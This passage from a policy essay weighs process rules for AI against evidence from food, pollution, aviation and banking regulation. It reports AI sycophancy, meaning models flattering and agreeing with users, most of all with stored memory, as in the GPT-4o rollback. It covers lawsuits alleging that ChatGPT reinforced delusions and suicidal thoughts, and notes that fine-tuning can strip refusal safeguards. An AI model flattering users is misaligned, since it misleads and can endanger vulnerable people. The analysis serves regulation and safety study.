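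OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included adjustments to memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The update went through several checks before release:

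- **Offline tests**, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good.
- **User trials** suggested that the small number of people who tried the new version liked it.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.
- **Safety tests** concentrated on harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

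OpenAI's managers released the model because its test results were good, despite a few experts' vague unease. The company now calls that the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and other signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

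The company then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is only a tester's impression. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

### Which rule would have caught it

California's SB 53 did not yet exist, but a law like it would probably have made no difference, because flattery does not meet its definition of catastrophic risk. China's test checks for forbidden content, and a model can be dangerously agreeable without producing any. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to covering flattery, since signatories must study harmful manipulation and look for other risks to public health. But a company could easily have read "manipulation" as meaning deliberate propaganda.

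According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, EU law also never treats a developer's own later training of a model as creating a new model. The developer must keep its documents up to date and continue to manage systemic risks. OpenAI's tests, however, gave the company little reason to think that anything important had changed.

A compulsory sycophancy test would very likely have caught the problem, but someone would have had to think to require it. A more general rule could require a senior manager to answer testers' objections in writing before a launch. That might have helped, though OpenAI's managers did consider the objections and released the model anyway.

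The most useful rule would probably have required developers to release updates gradually, monitor them, and keep the old version ready. It would not have prevented the mistake, but fewer people would have used the faulty version. OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group and misread the result, so even this rule would have depended on the developer knowing what to look for.

### Harm that builds up over weeks

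Developers usually test a model in short conversations with no history. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) instead used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Models tended to become more agreeable when they had this background, especially as a stored profile of the user, which raised agreement by 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a larger comparison of 14 models, helps to separate the effects of personal content and conversation length. Adding a user profile made every model agree inappropriately more often, by 0.3 to 21 percentage points. Thirteen of the models also did so more often after a conversation with personal content than after one about science and technology. But 32,000 tokens of purely analytical conversation, about the length of a short book, slightly reduced inappropriate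 agreement on average. So personal content seems to matter more than length, although the researchers tested only one length.

The design of the memory system also affects the risk. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems, which pick out facts from old conversations and store them. The models were more sycophantic with these systems than when they received the old conversations themselves, and much of the increase came from the step that picks out the facts. Developers choose that step and can test it before release with invented users, so a process rule can readily cover this part of the risk.

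These experiments measured models' answers, not their effects on people. The best evidence on those effects comes from a four-week experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

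People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. But the researchers did not assign how long people used it, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the extra use. Voice users did better than text users at ordinary levels of use, but this advantage faded with heavy use. Personal topics led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than freely chosen ones, so it would be hard to write a simple rule based on these results.

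Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the study had no group that used no chatbot, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT caused the drop. Participants averaged only about five minutes of use a day and their average age was about 40, so the study provides little evidence about teenagers who talk to a chatbot for hours.

### What the lawsuits allege

Several lawsuits concern much heavier use. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the family alleges in its complaint that Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, that it became his "closest confidant" over months and thousands of interactions, and that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them.

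OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, and the other two concern people who say months of conversation led to psychosis.

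All of these are allegations, and no court seems to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. A similar case against the chatbot company Character.AI settled before a court ruled on the merits, according to Mondaq. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, a ruling that only lets the case continue.

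The Raine case raises a problem for testing regardless of who wins. A test that scored each answer separately would have counted each of those referrals as a success, but it could not have shown whether the conversations as a whole were helping him or making things worse. A court trial could also establish what OpenAI's systems detected and what the company did about it, which no controlled study can.

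### When a customer becomes a developer

Responsibility is harder to assign once another company has changed the model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, a change counts as significant if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

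Suppose a company adapts a model for hospitals, and the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train. The company would become a provider if its own training used more than 2 × 10^25 operations. If it used 1% of the original amount, or 6 × 10^23, it would reach only 3% of that threshold.

A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. The hospital company's limit would then be six times lower just because the original developer had kept its figures secret.

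A company whose changes to a model exceed the threshold has to document only those changes and the new data, but if the original model posed systemic risk, the company must also notify the European Commission and manage that risk. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably foresee the effects of such a large change. It also acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold.

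Small changes can still be dangerous. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, review research showing that fine-tuning can override a model's training to refuse harmful requests. They also cite a study of improvements that take little computation, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Most of these raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the computation of the original training. The one-third rule would miss nearly all of these changes.

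The European Commission could argue that removing a model's safeguards significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computation it takes, since the one-third figure is only indicative. But its *General FAQ* says companies will become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". It also says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

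Williams and colleagues would put most of the burden on the original developer, for example by requiring it to limit risky modifications. This is sensible when the developer hosts the model on its own servers, because it can check customers' training data and retest the modified copy. They would only add direct duties for companies that modify models if those companies could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. A duty on everyone who modifies a model would cover a huge and varied group, including individuals.

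### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do to their copies or take the copies back, so its last real chance to reduce the risk comes before it publishes the weights. A good process rule would require the developer to remove the safeguards from a test copy and assess the model in that state, because some users will remove them too. EU law requires adversarial testing only for models with systemic risk, so many open-weight models are exempt.

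It is hard to know how much harm modified models have done. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable examples, perhaps because investigators rarely learn which model someone used or whether anyone had modified it. Modified image generators may well have produced some sexual deepfakes, but this is mostly inference.

An advantage of downloadable models is that a company adapting one can examine it properly. Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, proposed extending this access to closed models. A developer that wanted to sell its model for hiring, medicine, education or finance would have to give the buyer the model itself and records of its data and training. The buyer could then test the model as often as it liked, without paying for every request, and would take full responsibility for the result.

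This would give regulators one company to hold responsible, and that company would know how people were using the model. But a small hospital supplier probably could not run a frontier model, let alone find a fault that its developer had missed. Copies of the weights on many companies' computers would also be easier to steal. Engler concedes that the proposal would not reduce misuse such as deepfakes and would probably make it slightly worse. The proposal suits modest models for specialised jobs much better than the most capable ones, for which supervised access to the developer's copy would be safer.

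### Duties that continue after release

Rare harms are a good reason to continue process duties after release. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 10,000 each month. A month-long trial with 1,000 people would have about a 10% chance of including a case, while a release to a million people would produce about 100 cases a month. A developer could expand access in steps and check for such cases before each step, but this would work only if the developer could recognise them.

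California's rules on companion chatbots are the clearest attempt to put this kind of duty into law. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. Governor Newsom signed a stricter law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, in September. Most of its duties begin in July 2027, according to Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*. Companies that let children use their chatbots will have to:

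- assess the risk of harms to children, including severe psychological harm, before releasing a new or "substantially modified" chatbot;
- undergo independent audits;
- turn off long-term memory and push notifications by default;
- refer children in crisis to help and, if a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line.

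The law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. The rule on memory fits the experimental evidence well. The duty to assess modified chatbots could have applied to a change like the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI had expected that update to be fairly subtle. A company that misjudges a change this way may also decide it needs no assessment. Regulators could avoid the problem by requiring a short set of tests for every update and a full assessment if the results change.

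Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California's new laws also limit the length of chatbot sessions. The evidence for limiting sessions is weaker, because heavy use is associated with loneliness but may not cause it.

Other states are considering similar rules, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced this year. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to influence the definitions so that some of their main products would be exempt.

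### The privacy objection

A company can only notice that someone is in danger by monitoring what people tell its chatbot, and many people tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor. Automating the monitoring does not solve this privacy problem, because detectors make mistakes. Suppose 10 million people use a service and 10,000 of them are in crisis. A detector that finds 90% of those people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 109,000 people, of whom only 9,000 are in crisis. Employees who check every alert will read the private conversations of about 100,000 people who did not need help, but without those checks the company may alarm parents for no reason.

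People who expect this may stop confiding in the chatbot, including some it would have referred to a crisis line. Age checks raise a related worry, because companies that cannot get a user's age from a phone or computer may have to ask for a face scan or identity document.

Privacy protections can make harm harder to detect. A California State Assembly analysis of chatbot legislation describes an "ephemeral mode" that permanently deletes conversations within 48 hours. This protects users from leaks, but it also prevents the company from seeing that a user has been getting worse over months. The user's family would also have less evidence if it later sued.

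Legislators can reduce the conflict by distinguishing between helping a person and studying a product. An automated system can offer a crisis line during a conversation without showing the conversation to an employee. A regulator needs totals more than names to learn whether an update is harmful. A 2025 draft bill, described in another California State Assembly analysis, would have required yearly counts of how often companies detected suicidal thoughts, with no personal information. Yearly counts would come too late to catch a bad update, but a developer could compare the same counts each day during a gradual release. Researchers could study harm that develops over months by following volunteers who share their conversations, although the people at greatest risk may be the least likely to volunteer.

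## Whether process rules have improved outcomes in other industries

Comparing the number of people harmed before and after a new rule would show fairly directly whether the rule worked. Nobody can do this yet for AI process rules, because the EU could not enforce its duties for general-purpose models until August 2026 and California's first incident summaries are not due until 2027. Other industries have had similar rules for decades. American factories plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, food companies write their own safety plans, Boeing checks parts of its own aircraft on the government's behalf, and banks have official guidance on testing their financial models. Some of these arrangements have worked much better than others.

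### Planning to pollute less

In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted management-based rules on toxic chemicals, broadly similar to the Massachusetts law that requires firms to write a plan but not to carry it out. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) uses records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those subject to such a rule with those that weren't. This is much better than looking only at the regulated plants, whose pollution might have fallen anyway as technology improved.

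Plants that were required to plan reduced the total weight of their toxic releases by more than plants that weren't. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, which could mean replacing a toxic solvent instead of treating its waste.

A duty to write a plan can change what a firm does even if the firm is free to ignore the plan. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that firms miss some improvements because looking for them costs money. Suppose a study of a plant's chemicals would cost $20,000 and reveal a way to save $15,000. A sensible manager wouldn't pay for it voluntarily. But if the law requires the study, the manager may as well make the change and save the $15,000, and the plant pollutes less.

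*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* covers a wider group of state pollution-prevention programmes and a 1990 federal law, and also finds strong evidence that such measures can affect pollution. It adds that closer monitoring could raise or lower the releases plants report, depending on how well regulators can verify the reports.

Both studies rely on plants' own reports, which can be misleading. Suppose a plant must report its releases of a chemical only if it uses at least 10,000 pounds of it. If the plant cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, all of its releases disappear from the data, although its use fell by only about 2%. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller) reports that this effect may account for up to 40% of the apparent fall in toxic releases in Massachusetts. The state had partly credited its planning law for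 an 87% fall between 1990 and 1999. Many other New England states also saw better-than-average declines without a comparable law, so Massachusetts probably gave its law too much credit.

Bennear's comparison with unregulated plants avoids some of these problems. Regulated plants reported taking extra steps to reduce pollution at its source, which suggests that the improvement wasn't just a change in reporting, although this evidence also comes from the plants themselves.

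### Food companies that write their own safety plans

The American rule for meat and poultry plants is part of a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP, which many countries now use. After the rule took effect, Salmonella became roughly 10% to 60% less common in American meat and poultry, depending on the product. The combined rate of seven bacterial illnesses often caught from food fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that neither figure accounts for other possible causes, such as changes in how people cook.

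Compliance was much worse than these results suggest. When the Department of Agriculture examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44 of them. Forty-two had not analysed their hazards completely. Even a poor plan may have made plants a little more careful, or contamination may have fallen mostly for other reasons. A simple before-and-after comparison can't show which explanation is right.

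The department had inspectors at every meat plant, but they had traditionally inspected carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. They could check whether a plant followed its plan, but most could not judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought reviewing all the plans in their areas would take up to five more years.

The Food and Drug Administration had an even harder job regulating fish processors. Its inspectors came once a year and examined one product line. About half the time that line was not running, so they could only read the paperwork. A company could hide a problem by leaving it out of its plan, and this was easiest with hazards that only an expert insider would notice. Three years after the rule began, most processors still did not have an acceptable plan, although their hygiene had improved.

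The best evidence comes from the Food and Drug Administration's rule on fruit juice. In *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, Minor and Parrett (2017) used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change in illnesses in the regulated group from 1998 to 2008 with the change in a group the rule did not affect, so that a general improvement in food safety would not be credited to the rule. They found that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared well with its estimated cost.

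The juice rule also set a measurable target, which many safety plans lack. After a large outbreak linked to apple juice in 1996, expert advisers recommended that companies write HACCP plans and also meet a "5-log" standard, which means killing all but one in 100,000 of the relevant germs, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Recent FDA Juice HACCP Regulations*. The final rule included this standard. A company could choose its own method, such as heat or ultraviolet light, but an inspector could ask it to prove that the method worked. Minor and Parrett's result is therefore evidence for a plan combined with a measurable target, and it doesn't show how well the plan would have worked alone.

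### Boeing's checks on the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers do much of the work of certifying their own designs. Some Boeing employees examine designs and tests for the agency while Boeing pays them. This has advantages, since Boeing's engineers know its aircraft best and the FAA could not hire enough people to repeat all their work.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. In its final report in September 2020, the House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of transparency and the FAA's "grossly insufficient" oversight.

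Boeing had assumed pilots would react to a mistaken activation of MCAS within about four seconds, but in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing had not told the FAA about this. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, had already concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. Different groups of officials had received different pieces of information, and nobody combined them.

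Boeing also had strong reasons not to draw attention to MCAS. It was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training. About 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work for the FAA, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 people. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the respondents who did this work reported undue pressure.

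Commercial flying had become extremely safe under much the same system, so the crashes don't prove that delegation always fails. But they do show that a company can know enough to spot a fatal flaw, and have a legal process for reporting it, without the regulator finding out. Congress tightened the rules in December 2020, partly by requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

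### Banks and their models

Banks use mathematical models to estimate things like how many borrowers will default. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaces guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes good practice as keeping an inventory of models, documenting them, and normally validating each one before first using it. The bank should then keep comparing the model's estimates with actual results. If a model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default and 4% do, the bank may need to adjust it or build a new one.

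The guidance's most useful idea for AI is "effective challenge", which means that the people who question a model should have the expertise to understand it, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get it changed. Boeing's certification staff had the expertise but not enough independence or influence. An AI company could easily have the same problem if its safety team reported to the manager responsible for launching the product.

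The guidance has become a weaker model for AI law. Under the current version, supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads the bank to break the law or behave unsafely. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to work out suitable controls for them. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reported in July that the agencies planned to ask for information on both.

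The exclusion is understandable, because lenders eventually learn whether a forecast of loan default was right, while many of a chatbot's answers are never checked so clearly. The Federal Reserve says the guidance reflects 15 years of experience, which makes it a good source of ideas. But it is weak evidence that those ideas work, because the Federal Reserve provides no figures on whether the earlier version reduced losses.

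### What the successes had in common

The cases differ in whether officials could measure the result, whether the company gained from complying, and whether anyone could effectively challenge its work:

| Case | Measurable result? | Did the company gain? | Who could challenge its work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemicals | Roughly, from plants' own reports | Sometimes, by wasting less | Varied; in Massachusetts, a state-authorised planner certified the plan |
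| Meat | Yes, by testing for Salmonella | Partly, because outbreaks drive customers away | Inspectors, though few could judge the plan itself |
| Juice | Yes, by testing the treatment and counting illnesses | Partly, for the same reason | Inspectors with a numerical standard |
| 737 MAX | Not the risk of a crash | Not in the short term, since it feared delay and extra training | A small FAA office without key information |
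| Bank models | Often, by comparing forecasts with results | Often, because a bad forecast can lose money | The bank's own experts, if they had enough influence |

Stavins and Miller's research suggests that management-based rules are likely to be the cheapest option when firms differ greatly, the risk is hard to measure and uncertain in extent, and the regulator would need a lot of information to write ordinary rules. Generative AI fits this description well. But the clearest success, the rules for juice, came where officials could measure the result. A regulator may choose this kind of rule because it can't measure a risk, and then be unable to tell whether the rule is working.

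### How generative AI compares

Some of the harms that AI causes can be measured. A developer can count how often a model gives a bad answer to someone in crisis, much as a juice company can count germs. Catastrophes are too rare to measure this way. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 2% a year without process rules and 1% with them. The rules would halve the risk, but a decade without a disaster would be likely either way (82% without the rules and 90% with them). *Safety Regulations for High Hazard Industries* (Environmental Resource Center, 2017) describes the same difficulty with rules meant to prevent other rare disasters.

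After an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, the United States required companies to analyse what could go wrong at plants that handled dangerous chemicals. Damage claims in the industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the government adopted the rule only in 1992, so some of the fall may have come before it. Damage claims are also a poor measure of the chance of another accident like Bhopal.

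Researchers will also find it hard to repeat Bennear's comparison for AI. Factories in different states can have different rules, but a developer usually releases the same model across the country. California's law could make a model safer in Texas too, and comparing the two states would then show no effect.

For some AI risks, following the rule also serves the developer's interest. A compulsory test might find faults that the developer would want to fix because its customers dislike them, just as a factory might find savings it had overlooked. When customers like the fault, or it mainly endangers other people, the developer has less reason to fix it, and its position is closer to Boeing's.

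**The inspector's skill and staff** are a smaller problem for AI regulation than they seem. American meat inspectors had about 5,000 plants to cover and could not review every plant's plan, whereas even the EU's small evaluation unit can probably read the plans of all the frontier developers. But the FAA had about 45 people overseeing Boeing alone and still missed the danger of MCAS. An AI regulator therefore needs the right to see test results that a developer would rather leave out of its report, and staff who can recognise a bad result.

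The regulator also has to keep checking. Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, compliance with management-based rules can slip until companies just "go through the motions". Companies may naturally put in less effort over time, because they often find the cheapest improvements when they write their first plan and gain less from later ones. The risk is greater for AI than for juice, because a heat treatment that kills germs this year will probably still work next year, while a safety plan written for a chatbot may be nearly useless for an agent.

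### Two readings of the same record

Supporters of process rules can point out that the pollution and juice rules worked in industries where officials could not easily have told each company what to do. Coglianese and Crum cite both to argue for management-based regulation of AI, but accept that success is never guaranteed. Coglianese and Lazer add that such rules may not need to be perfect if the alternatives are no better. By this argument, the violations at 44 of 47 meat plants justify training inspectors rather than abandoning the plans.

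Sceptics can find support in work by some of the same researchers. *Flexible Environmental Regulation* (Bennear and Coglianese 2012) concludes that many flexible approaches sometimes work to some degree, but that results vary. It leaves open whether the gains, which are sometimes small and at times only potential, justify wider use. A sceptic would add that the successes mostly concerned frequent, countable harms, and that the 737 MAX shows such rules can fail when the danger is rare and the company is reluctant to discuss it.

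Supporters of process rules seem to have the better case about everyday AI harms, and sceptics about catastrophic ones, though the evidence on catastrophes is thin. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, safety rules that require management systems tend to operate alongside narrower rules on particular sources of risk. The juice rule similarly added a numerical standard to the company's own plan. An AI law could do the same for risks that officials already know how to test. But nobody yet has a standard for loss of control as good as counting germs, so officials would have to rely much more on questioning the developer's judgement.
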